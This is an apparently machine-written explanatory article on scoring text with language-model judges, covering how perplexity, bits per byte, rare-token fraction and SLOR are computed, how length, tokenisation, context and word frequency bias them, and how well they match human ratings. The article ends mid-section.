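# Autoregressive language models as judges of fluency and plausibility: how perplexity and rare-token scores are biased, and how to control for it

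## What a language model's score of a text measures

An autoregressive language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each item that could come next. "Autoregressive" means that each prediction depends only on the text before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the prefix is "So long and thanks for" and the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller amounts to "your" and "that". To generate text, a program draws one item from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. Chatbots such as Claude and GPT produce their answers this way.

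A researcher can also use these probabilities to score an existing text, by running the model over it from left to right and recording the probability the model gave to each item that came next. High probabilities throughout mean that the text was predictable to that model. A language model used this way, with its parameters frozen, is called a judge. Judges cost little to run and need no human raters, and some researchers treat their scores as a measure of how well written a text is.

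### From token probabilities to perplexity

The items are tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A word missing from the vocabulary splits into smaller pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so a judge can score any text at all. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole text of *N* tokens as a product:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_N) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)\,P(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)\cdots P(w_N \mid w_1, \dots, w_{N-1})$$

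The rule holds exactly for any probability distribution. Only the factors on the right are estimates, and they come from the judge.

The product shrinks with every token and soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Researchers therefore work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the judge gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of 0; a token at one half has 0.69, and a token at one in ten thousand has 9.2. (Some studies also count the tokens below a threshold of that kind and report their share, the rare-token fraction.)

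A long text has a larger total surprisal than a short one merely because it has more tokens. Perplexity removes this by averaging over tokens, and then undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The definition requires a model that predicts in one direction. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that perplexity is not well defined for models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words from the context on both sides.

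A very small judge makes the arithmetic visible. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, built one by counting pairs of adjacent words in 9,332 sentences that people had put to a restaurant information system in Berkeley. This judge takes only the one preceding word into account, where a modern one takes in thousands, but the calculation is the same. Here are two sentences under it, with the end of the sentence counted as a token:

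| Token | "I want English food": probability | Surprisal (nats, rounded) | "I want Chinese food": probability | Surprisal (nats, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| English / Chinese | 0.0011 | 6.81 | 0.0065 | 5.04 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Whole sentence | 0.000031 | 10.39 | 0.00019 | 8.57 |

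Dividing 10.39 nats by five tokens gives an average of 2.08 nats per token, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 8. The sentence about Chinese food has a perplexity of about 5.6. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that a perplexity of 8 corresponds to choosing among eight equally likely options at each step.

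The two sentences are equally good English. Their scores differ almost entirely because of one row of the table, which is based on very few examples. "Want" occurs 927 times in the Berkeley sentences, followed by "Chinese" six times and "English" once. Jurafsky and Martin describe this kind of regularity as cultural rather than linguistic. The callers wanted Chinese food more often, and that preference affects the score of a sentence.

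### Fluency, acceptability, plausibility and quality

Researchers have taken low perplexity as a sign of at least four properties. Fluency is how natural and well formed a text seems to competent readers of its variety of the language. Acceptability is how natural native speakers rate a sentence, typically on a seven-point scale, and it depends on more than grammar. Plausibility is how likely it is that what a sentence describes could be true. Overall quality covers whatever else a reader may want from a text, including truth.

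"The laptop bought the teacher" is fluent and grammatical, but implausible because it describes something impossible. It comes from a set of test sentences that Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) used in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* to measure what language models have learned about the world. Language models used as judges usually give it a lower probability than "The teacher bought the laptop", which contains the same words in a different order. The same lower score is correct if a researcher wants to measure plausibility, but an error if they want to measure fluency.

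Plausibility can also hide a grammatical mistake. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) scored a handful of short sentences with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many researchers still use as a judge. The grammatical sentence "The moons emerge" had a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". They attribute this to people on Earth writing about one moon far more often than about several. In their account, the log probability of a sentence is roughly the log probability of its message (what the writer wanted to convey) minus a penalty for each grammatical error, so an unusual message can lower the log probability more than a mistake does. Noam Chomsky made a related point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which speakers recognise as grammatical although it was, at the time, extremely improbable.

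The most ambitious of the four readings is that the score measures quality. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026), in *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, list perplexity among the measures that estimate quality when there is no reference text to compare with. The argument is that a large model has learned the language well, so the probability it gives a text should reflect how good the text is. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested this with the large version of GPT-2 on 2,786 passages from selected Wikipedia articles, which they had reason to assume were good. If perplexity measured quality, the scores should have been close together, but they varied widely. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages scored lower. Deleting the last punctuation mark, which hardly changes how a passage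 reads, raised the average from 169 to 280. A few extreme passages probably account for much of that average, since the standard deviation was above 1,000, but the wide spread among good passages is harder to explain this way.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* notes that a model can give high probability to a false statement as easily as to a true one. Low perplexity is therefore not evidence that a text is correct.

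### Testing a model and scoring a text

Perplexity began as a way to test language models, and it is reliable for that purpose. In a typical case, Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*: one that used only the frequency of single words, one that used the preceding word, and one that used the two preceding words. On 1.5 million words from the same newspaper that were not used in training, the models had perplexities of 962, 170 and 109, respectively. Because the test text was the same for all three, the differences can only come from the models, and the model with the lowest perplexity predicts the newspaper best. The comparison is valid as long as the models share a vocabulary and none of the test text has leaked into the training text.

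Scoring texts uses the same formula as comparing models, but the model stays fixed, the texts vary, and the researcher attributes differences in score to the texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows why this change matters. Human text has some unpredictability that even a perfect model could not remove. This amount is constant when models are compared on the same text, so it cancels out. It can differ between texts, however, so a text generator can lower its score simply by producing less varied output.

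Using perplexity to score texts instead of models changes how a high value is interpreted. Jurafsky and Martin trained one set of models on Shakespeare's works and another on the *Wall Street Journal*, had both generate sentences, and found hardly any phrases in common. They conclude that such models are close to useless as predictors when the training text and the test text differ that much. If the newspaper model gave *Hamlet* a very high perplexity, someone testing models would conclude that it had the wrong training text, while someone scoring texts would count the same number against *Hamlet*. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the calculation alone can't show which interpretation is right.

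### Where researchers use the score

The most contested use today is in comparing generators whose likelihoods cannot be computed. Diffusion language models refine many token positions in parallel over a series of steps. Finding the probability of a finished text would require summing the probabilities of every sequence of steps that could have led to it, which is infeasible. According to Franca and Tong, the field has therefore largely settled on scoring the output of such models under a separate judge model, typically GPT-2 large, and calls the result generative perplexity.

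In acceptability research, linguists take two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the one that speakers accept.

Developers of language models also use judges to filter training data. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for Chinese law, reports that documents with a perplexity above 30 under a small Qwen model were often noisy or a poor match for the project's purposes. A high perplexity could therefore come from garbled text or from a clean document on an unfamiliar subject. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges are unreliable on the noisy or unfamiliar samples that a filter has to sort.

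Detectors of machine-written text can use low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship rather than fluency. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, does this with five judges from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families, because machine output has systematically lower perplexity under these models than human writing. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three commercial models rewrote people's personal narratives. Average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 22.8 to 17.7 when GPT-5.4 did the rewriting, and by smaller amounts with Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study interprets the drop as evidence that the stories had become more typical of what the judge had learned, not that they had become better.

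Researchers who intervene on a model, for instance by altering its internal activations to push it towards a topic, use perplexity to check that they have not damaged its writing. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) examined this check in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. Across 48 combinations of model and intervention, they found zero rank correlation between perplexity and fluency ratings from a large language model. Those ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own. Some interventions made a model repeat itself, which lowered perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", continued for two lines, had a perplexity of 4.29. Other interventions led to fluent but unusual sentences with high perplexity, such as "What is the sound of the carrot?", which scored 50.31.

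A low score counts in favour of keeping a document in a data filter, but as evidence of machine authorship in a detector. Both uses can work even if the score doesn't measure fluency, as long as low scores correlate with useful training text for the filter and with machine authorship for the detector. These correlations don't justify reporting the score as a measure of fluency.

### Closeness to what the judge learned

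A judge's score measures how close a text is to what the judge learned from its training text. Fluency raises the score because most training text is readable, and a scrambled sentence gets a far lower probability than the same words in their proper order. But the score also depends on how often writers mention something. Hu and colleagues note that "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because writers refer to a man more often than to someone with an uncommon name. Kauf and colleagues find that the score is also affected by the frequency of individual words, the length of the text and the way the vocabulary divides it into tokens. They also point to reporter bias, which is people's tendency to write down what is new or unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Because of this bias, even a judge that has learned its training text perfectly has learned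 a distorted record of what is common in the world.

A toy language from Jurafsky and Martin shows how a model's training text can bias its perplexity scores. The language has three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and any word may follow any other, so all strings are equally well formed. A model trained mostly on "red" might give that word a probability of 0.8 at every step and the other two 0.1 each. Under this model, "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of about 1.9, while "blue blue blue blue red" has a perplexity of about 6.6. Under a model that learned the three words in equal numbers, both strings have a perplexity of exactly 3.

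## Computing perplexity and the rare-token fraction

In Hugging Face's documentation, GPT-2 large has a perplexity of 16.44 on the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues used the same model to score 2,786 passages from the same test portion and got an average perplexity of 412. Both figures are correct, because the formula for perplexity leaves several choices open, mainly how much context each token gets and how to average over many texts. If a researcher doesn't set these, the program uses its defaults.

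### The first token

A judge has probabilities only for the tokens in its own vocabulary, so the researcher first splits the text into tokens with the judge's own tokeniser. The chain rule includes the probability of the first token with nothing before it, but an autoregressive model needs some context to predict from. The researcher can either put a special start token before the text to provide that context, or leave the first token out and start scoring at the second.

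*Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) measured perplexity with and without a start token on 57,711 X-ray reports. Mean perplexity was 9.12 with the start token and 8.21 without it for LLaMA 2-7B, a general-purpose model, and 80.34 and 38.70 for BioGPT, a biomedical model. Most of the other models also had lower perplexity without the start token, but the GPT-2 models did not. Adding a start token brings the first real token, which is usually hard to predict, into the average. It also adds the start token to the context of every later token, which may make those tokens easier or harder to predict, depending on how the start token was used in training.

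One extra token can dominate the score of a short sentence, though it hardly affects the average over a thousand-token text. The perplexity metric in Hugging Face's evaluation library adds a start token by default, but the code that produced the 16.44 figure does not.

### The context window

A judge can process only a limited number of tokens at once (1,024 for GPT-2), so a longer text needs several passes. The fastest method cuts the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The first tokens of each block are harder to predict because they have almost no context. Hugging Face reports a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2 with this method.

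The lower figure, 16.44, comes from overlapping windows. The window moves forward 512 tokens at a time, and only the tokens new to it count towards the score. Each scored token therefore has at least 512 tokens of context, except at the beginning of the text. Moving the window one token at a time would match the definition of perplexity even more closely, but would take a separate pass for every token.

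Truncation is simpler. Hugging Face's evaluation library cuts any text that exceeds the judge's maximum length down to that length, so GPT-2's score for a long essay is based only on the opening.

### Averaging within texts and across them

Each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and the program records the surprisal of the token that came next. Storing all the surprisals makes it possible to compute perplexity, bits per byte and the rare-token fraction without running the judge again.

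The perplexity of a single text is the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token. For a collection, a researcher can pool all the tokens and compute one perplexity, or compute a perplexity for each text and average those. Hugging Face's evaluation library averages over texts. In an example from its documentation, three texts have perplexities of 8.18, 33.42 and 27.01, and the reported mean is 22.87. If the three texts were equally long, pooling their tokens would give about 19.5.

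The gap can be far larger when lengths differ. Suppose a collection contains a 990-token text with a perplexity of 15 and a 10-token heading with a perplexity of 1,000. The mean of the two perplexities is 508, while the pooled perplexity is 15.6. Something similar probably explains much of the gap on WikiText-2. Wang and colleagues scored each passage on its own and averaged the perplexities, which had a standard deviation of 3,546. Hugging Face joined all the passages into one stream and pooled the tokens, so each heading contributed only a few tokens to the average and was scored with the preceding article as context.

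Pooling tokens across texts suits questions about the collection as a whole, but it gives long texts more weight. When comparing writers or generators, each text should usually count equally. It is then safer to average the texts' mean surprisals and exponentiate the result, or to report the median perplexity, because a few extreme texts can determine the average of the perplexities.

*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, notes that frequent strings can dominate perplexity and hide differences on other strings, so it also records an average log probability for each vocabulary entry.

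### Judges with different vocabularies

Perplexity depends on the average surprisal per token, and judges with different vocabularies split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two judges give a sentence the same probability, with a total surprisal of 60 nats. If one judge splits the sentence into 20 tokens, its average is 3 nats and its perplexity is 20.1. If the other splits it into 25, its average is 2.4 nats and its perplexity is 11.0. Both judges predict the sentence equally well, but the second has a lower perplexity because it uses more tokens.

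Splitting words lowers the average surprisal per token because the end of a word is easy to guess from its beginning. *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models' perplexities on the same text to detect false statements, gives the example of a tokeniser that splits "Word" into "Wo" and "rd". Most of the surprisal falls on "Wo", and "rd" adds a token that is easy to predict. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge scores text in a script that was absent from its training text. The tokeniser falls back on single bytes, so the number of tokens rises and the perplexity drops, even though the judge has learned nothing about the language.

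The common remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Computers store text as bytes, and their number is the same whichever judge does the scoring. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of bytes *B*, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total surprisal}}{B \ln 2} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{\text{average surprisal per token}}{\ln 2}$$

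The second form, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses, converts a published perplexity to bits per byte by multiplying its logarithm, which is the average surprisal, by the number of tokens per byte. If the sentence in the example has 100 bytes, both judges give it 0.87 bits per byte, as they should. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up the text of scanned books, switched from perplexity to bits per byte, with a small Qwen model as the judge.

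Bits per byte isn't comparable across languages. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, so the same content can have very different byte counts. A Hindi text can score lower than its English translation just because its total bits are divided by more bytes.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokeniser, although researchers often describe it that way. The paper considers uniform models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Such a model's perplexity equals the size of its vocabulary, so a per-token comparison favours the smallest vocabulary. With bits per byte, a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. The score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000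 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two uniform models differed by 0.88 bits per byte because their vocabularies were built by different methods.

They also prove that no measure can at once give its best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions the same score, and rank all untrained models equally. Bits per byte fails only the last condition. This seems the right one to give up when scoring texts, because nobody would use an untrained judge, but two judges that make the same predictions about a text should give it the same score. It is less clear how much of the advantage an untrained model gets from its tokeniser remains after training.

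Bits per byte also doesn't show which model is the better judge. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers, on a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The correlation between a model's bits per byte on the grammatical sentences and its accuracy at picking them was 0.02.

### The rare-token fraction

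The rare-token fraction is the share of tokens whose probability falls below a fixed threshold, here 10<sup>-4</sup>:

$$\text{rare-token fraction} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}) < 10^{-4}\,\}$$

"Rare" here means improbable in context. "The" is among the most frequent words in English, but it counts as rare wherever the judge gives it a probability below the threshold, as it might directly after another "the". "Angeles" is much less frequent, and after "Los" it is close to certain. (Corrections for a word's overall frequency are a separate matter, important mainly when scoring single sentences.)

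*Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (Ruffenach, 2025) uses this threshold with GPT-2 as the judge. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess gives each a probability of about 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, and the threshold is five times that. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the same threshold is 26 times the uniform probability. For a judge that predicts single bytes, with 256 possibilities, it is far below the uniform probability. Reports of a rare-token fraction therefore need to name the judge as well as the threshold.

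The rare-token fraction has no simple counterpart to bits per byte, because it counts tokens and the later pieces of a split word are seldom rare. A judge that splits more words will therefore tend to give a lower fraction. A researcher could instead count rare words, applying the threshold to the highest perplexity among each word's tokens, which *Ask a Local* uses as the value for the whole word.

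Three artificial texts show how the rare-token fraction and perplexity can disagree:

| Text | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity | Rare-token fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tokens at probability 0.2, one at 10<sup>-6</sup> | 28.3 | 17 | 0.1 |
| The same, followed by ten more tokens at 0.2 | 44.4 | 9.2 | 0.05 |
| Ten tokens at probability 0.05 | 30.0 | 20 | 0 |

In the top row, one token accounts for 13.8 of the 28.3 nats, almost half of the total. Perplexity doesn't show this. The text in the bottom row has a similar perplexity, even though its surprisal is spread evenly and no single token is very unlikely. It has the highest perplexity of the three texts but the lowest rare-token fraction. A researcher looking for isolated errors would want the top text to stand out, which it does only when the texts are compared by rare-token fraction.

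The middle row has the same improbable token as the top row, but ten unremarkable tokens after it halve the rare-token fraction and nearly halve the perplexity. Both measures average over tokens, so a generator that continues fluently after an error can dilute the error's effect on its scores.

The rare-token fraction ignores how far a token falls below the threshold. If the improbable token had a probability of 10<sup>-12</sup>, the perplexity of the first text would rise from 17 to 67, but the fraction would stay at 0.1. Near the threshold, however, a small difference in probability can change the fraction. Tokens with probabilities of 0.00009 and 0.00011 differ by only 0.2 nats, but only the first counts as rare, which changes the fraction by 0.1 in a ten-token text. Computing the fraction at several thresholds is a good way to check that a result doesn't depend on one of them.

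Log-rank measures are similar to perplexity, but they replace each token's probability with its rank in the judge's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable, and average the logarithm of that rank. The top-ranked token contributes zero, even if its probability is only 0.05. Each token in the bottom row of the table could rank anywhere from first to twentieth, because at most twenty tokens can have a probability of 0.05 or more. Unlike perplexity and the rare-token fraction, rank can therefore distinguish an unexpected token from an open context in which every continuation is fairly improbable.

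### Length, repetition and punctuation

Wang and colleagues scored passages of 3 to 481 tokens and found that perplexity became relatively stable only above about 100 tokens. Short texts have higher perplexity partly because the first few tokens have little context. If the first token of a text has a loss of 9 nats and every other token has a loss of 3, the perplexity is 67 for a five-token text and 21 for a hundred-token text.

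Later sentences also become easier to predict once the judge has the earlier ones as context. In one example, two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero were scored separately. The first had 17 tokens and a perplexity of 77.3, and the second had 10 tokens and a perplexity of 187.9. Pooling those scores over all 27 tokens would give about 107. Scored as one text, the sentences had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either had alone. Splitting a document into sentences before scoring it therefore raises its perplexity, even though the words are the same.

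To imitate a generator that gets stuck, they took the last few tokens of each passage and repeated them:

| Addition to each passage | Average perplexity | Share of passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token, once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token, three times | 88 | 25% |
| Last five tokens, once | 50 | 39% |
| Last ten tokens, once | 36 | 2.4% |
| Last ten tokens, twelve times | 4.8 | 0% |

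Repeating a single token raised the perplexity of most passages, as a reader would want, yet the average fell from 412 to 235. This is possible only if perplexity fell sharply in a minority of passages where it had been very high, so the averages in the table overstate the effect on a typical passage. The last column is better evidence, since it shows that perplexity fell or stayed the same in nearly every passage after one repetition of ten tokens, and rose in none after three repetitions. Lengthening the text also lowers perplexity, but ten extra tokens of ordinary prose would be unlikely to have such a uniform effect.

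The rare-token fraction does not protect against this. Once a judge predicts the pattern, repeated tokens have high probabilities, so they increase the total token count but not the rare-token count. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar weakness in a monitor that compares each token's log probability with the model's own uncertainty. On artificial streams of tokens, the monitor detected confident repetition 42% of the time and raised a false alarm on 63% of the healthy streams.

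Repetition needs a separate test. File compression can provide one, since text that repeats what came just before it compresses very well. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra trained a small reasoning model and used compression to check its output for loops. A program compressed each response in chunks and flagged the response if any chunk shrank to less than 5% of its original size.

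In their punctuation experiment, Wang and colleagues also deleted every punctuation mark, which raised average perplexity to 690, compared with 280 when they deleted only the last mark. Part of the effect of deleting the last mark is arithmetic. A full stop at the end of a sentence is easy to predict, so deleting it removes a low value from the average negative log-probability. If a ten-token text has a perplexity of 100 and its full stop contributes 0.5 nats, deleting the full stop raises the perplexity to 158. In a hundred-token text with a perplexity of 20, the same deletion raises it to only 20.5. This fits their observation that short passages changed the most. Formal prose and chat messages could differ in perplexity for this reason alone, because chat writers often leave out the final full stop.

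Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, measured how context affects perplexity on much longer inputs. They used five judges from the LLaMA-3.2 and Qwen2.5 families to score web text in inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. They tested each judge both with the entire input as context and with a sliding window of 1,024 tokens. With the entire input, the perplexity of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 13.07 at 1,024 tokens to 10.31 at 8,192. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.06 at 1,024 tokens, so a longer context nearly made up for a tenfold difference in size. With the sliding window, the smaller model's perplexity was 13.05 at every input length, because the window never grew. Widening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens had a larger effect, reducing perplexity by 57 to 62%.

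They conclude that sliding windows underestimate what models can do with long inputs, and their numbers support this. Their abstract adds that sliding windows inflate performance on short inputs, but there is much less evidence for that. At 1,024 tokens the two methods never differed by more than 0.17, and for two of the five judges the sliding window gave the higher perplexity. It is also debatable whether a falling perplexity should count as a bias. The chain rule conditions each token on everything before it, so a judge that uses its context well should predict later tokens better.

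The problem arises when a researcher compares texts of different lengths and attributes the difference in scores to the writing. The researcher can avoid it by cutting all texts to the same length or by scoring only tokens that have a fixed amount of context before them. The second method keeps more of a long text but can't score texts shorter than the context it requires.

### Using low probability to detect gibberish

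Low-probability tests are also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model generates many solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If a successful solution contains a burst of nonsense, training reinforces the nonsense too. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, describes a test that rejects such solutions. A solution fails if any token has both an ID above 100,000 and a log probability more than 2 nats below that of a uniform guess. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this means a probability below about one in a million.

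A token's vocabulary number indicates roughly how rare it is. The usual algorithm builds a vocabulary by merging the most common pairs of symbols first, so high numbers belong to strings that were rare in the text used to build it. The test therefore flags only tokens that are both rare in general and improbable in context. According to *CWM*, the test stopped the growth of gibberish and worked better than detectors based on log probability and position alone. It uses the generator's own probabilities during sampling, and a separate judge such as GPT-2 might assign quite different ones.

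Washbourne and colleagues applied the same kind of test to ZAYA1-8B to find out where the nonsense comes from. Typically a single unrelated token, such as a Tibetan character or an unused vocabulary entry, appeared in the middle of a chain of reasoning, and the model then continued almost as before. They recorded the three most probable tokens at each point where this happened. The top one was a sensible continuation, most often "the", and the three together had a median probability of 0.7. The rest of the probability was spread over a very large number of other tokens, each extremely unlikely but together likely enough that a random draw sometimes picked one. The model also tended to be less certain before the nonsense appeared, perhaps because the problem was hard.

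On this account, the nonsense comes from sampling very improbable tokens at points where the model's most probable token was usually fine. The remedy tested, min-p sampling, removes tokens that are far less probable than the most probable one before drawing. In the worst version of the model, it reduced the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. A large drop is partly to be expected, because the test flags only extremely improbable tokens and min-p sampling removes nearly all of them. The lists of most probable tokens are stronger evidence for the explanation. They also show that a generator's rare-token fraction can depend on its sampling settings as well as on what it has learned.

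The CWM developers used the test to reject solutions during training, but Washbourne and colleagues consider it a good indicator that is neither precise nor sensitive enough to decide which responses should earn a reward. They also track a rare-token fraction, which they define as the share of tokens whose IDs are in the top 10% of the vocabulary. This measure ignores context, so it isn't comparable to a rare-token fraction based on the judge's probabilities.

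Perplexity would be a poor way to find a single nonsense token in a long response. In an early stage of ZAYA1-8B's reinforcement learning, the median response was about 17,600 tokens long. One token with a surprisal of 14 nats raises the average surprisal of a response that long by less than 0.001 nats, and its perplexity by less than 0.1%.

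## Scoring single sentences for plausibility and acceptability

One improbable word hardly affects the perplexity of a long text, but it can determine the score of a six-word sentence. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018) illustrate this in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a language model will most likely give the second a lower probability if its training text mentions Tuvalu less often than France.

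As in the Berkeley example with English and Chinese food, the scores differ because of one word. Training pushes a judge's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, where "a citizen of France" appears far more often than "a citizen of Tuvalu". A judge that gave both countries the same probability would predict that text less accurately.

"Tuvalu" is rare in this position for two reasons. Tuvalu has only about ten thousand inhabitants, so the sentence is true of very few men. Writers also seldom mention the country in any context. The first reason is relevant to plausibility, but neither is relevant to fluency.

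### Corrections for length and word frequency

Several formulas turn a sentence's probability into a score that should be closer to human ratings. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, compare five of them, including these four:

$$\text{LP} = \ln P(s) \qquad\qquad \text{MeanLP} = \frac{\ln P(s)}{|s|}$$

$$\text{PenLP} = \frac{\ln P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{0.8}} \qquad\qquad \text{SLOR} = \frac{\ln P(s) - \ln P_u(s)}{|s|}$$

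Here *P(s)* is the probability the judge assigns to the sentence, and |*s*| is the number of tokens in the sentence. *P<sub>u</sub>(s)* is the product of the tokens' unigram probabilities, which are their relative frequencies in the training text. A higher value is better for all four scores.

LP, the total log probability, favours short sentences. MeanLP is the average surprisal with the sign reversed, so it ranks sentences in the same order as perplexity. PenLP, the penalised length version, is a compromise between LP and MeanLP. Going from 10 tokens to 20 multiplies PenLP's divisor by 1.5, compared with 2 for MeanLP's. If two sentences of those lengths both have an average surprisal of 3 nats, their MeanLP is the same, but their PenLP is -14.4 for the shorter and -19.2 for the longer.

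SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also corrects for word frequency. The table gives the SLOR of the two citizen sentences. The probabilities are all invented, and each word counts as one token, although a real tokeniser might split "Tuvalu" into several.

| Invented example | France | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of "He is a citizen of" | -15.0 | -15.0 |
| Log probability of the country in context | -3.9 (probability 0.02) | -10.8 (probability 0.00002) |
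| LP | -18.9 | -25.8 |
| MeanLP | -3.2 | -4.3 |
| PenLP | -11.6 | -15.9 |
| Context-free log probability of "He is a citizen of" | -29.0 | -29.0 |
| Context-free log probability of the country | -9.2 (probability 0.0001) | -16.1 (probability 0.0000001) |
| SLOR | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The sentences have perplexities of 23 and 74, but the same SLOR. Hu and colleagues show why by rewriting SLOR as the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the tokens before it, which measures how much more probable each token is in context than on its own. "He is a citizen of" makes either country 200 times more probable, so the scores are equal.

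A real judge would rarely produce such an exact match. Suppose it gave "Tuvalu" a probability of 0.0001 in context, a thousand times its context-free probability. The SLOR of the Tuvalu sentence would rise to 3.5, above that of the France sentence. SLOR can therefore overcorrect when a judge is good at predicting rare words from context.

SLOR also removes some information about plausibility. Tuvalu is rarely mentioned in text partly because few people live there, and subtracting the name's context-free log probability discards this information along with everything else that makes the name rare. This is fine when studying fluency or acceptability, but less so when studying plausibility.

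### How well the corrected scores match human ratings

Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 outputs of four systems that shorten text. Three to five people had rated the fluency of each output from 1 to 3. With a recurrent neural network trained on news as the judge, SLOR correlated with the ratings at 0.45, compared with 0.40 for MeanLP and 0.33 for perplexity. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with human-written references, reached 0.43.

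Perplexity and MeanLP put the sentences in the same order, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.33 can only come from their different scales. The exponential in perplexity stretches the highest values, and Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is sensitive to such outliers. A researcher correlating perplexity with ratings should take its logarithm first or use a rank correlation.

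The correlation of 0.45 depends partly on differences between the four systems. Among the outputs of any one system, SLOR's correlation with the ratings was between 0.26 and 0.36. Kann and colleagues attribute the drop to the outputs within each system being similar in quality, which leaves less variation to predict. The raters also agreed only moderately with one another, which limits how high any correlation can be.

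The best correction can depend on which language model is the judge. Lau and colleagues machine-translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into each of four languages and back, which introduced many kinds of awkwardness. People then rated the naturalness of all 250 sentences, including the originals. With a small recurrent network, the correlation with these ratings was 0.53 for SLOR and 0.42 for PenLP. With GPT-2, it was 0.38 for SLOR and 0.56 for PenLP. When GPT-2 also had the article's three preceding sentences as context, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.58. The lack of context for the first tokens of an isolated sentence may affect some corrections more than others.

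Newer models appear to do better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which the length-normalised log probabilities of several open models had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 with human ratings. Part of the improvement may not come from the models, because the sentences and the type of correlation differ from those in the earlier experiments.

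SLOR can also be hard to apply because its context-free probabilities should come from the judge's own training text, which developers often keep private. Hu and colleagues estimated them from a million items of a public web collection, using each judge's tokeniser. This substitute is reasonable for a judge trained on general web text but poor for one trained on specialised text, such as medical reports.

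### Estimating the corrections from ratings

SLOR always subtracts the full context-free log probability and always divides by the full length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replace these fixed choices with two numbers estimated from human ratings. They call the method MORCELA (Magnitude-Optimized Regression for Controlling Effects on Linguistic Acceptability):

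$$\text{acceptability} \propto \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell}$$

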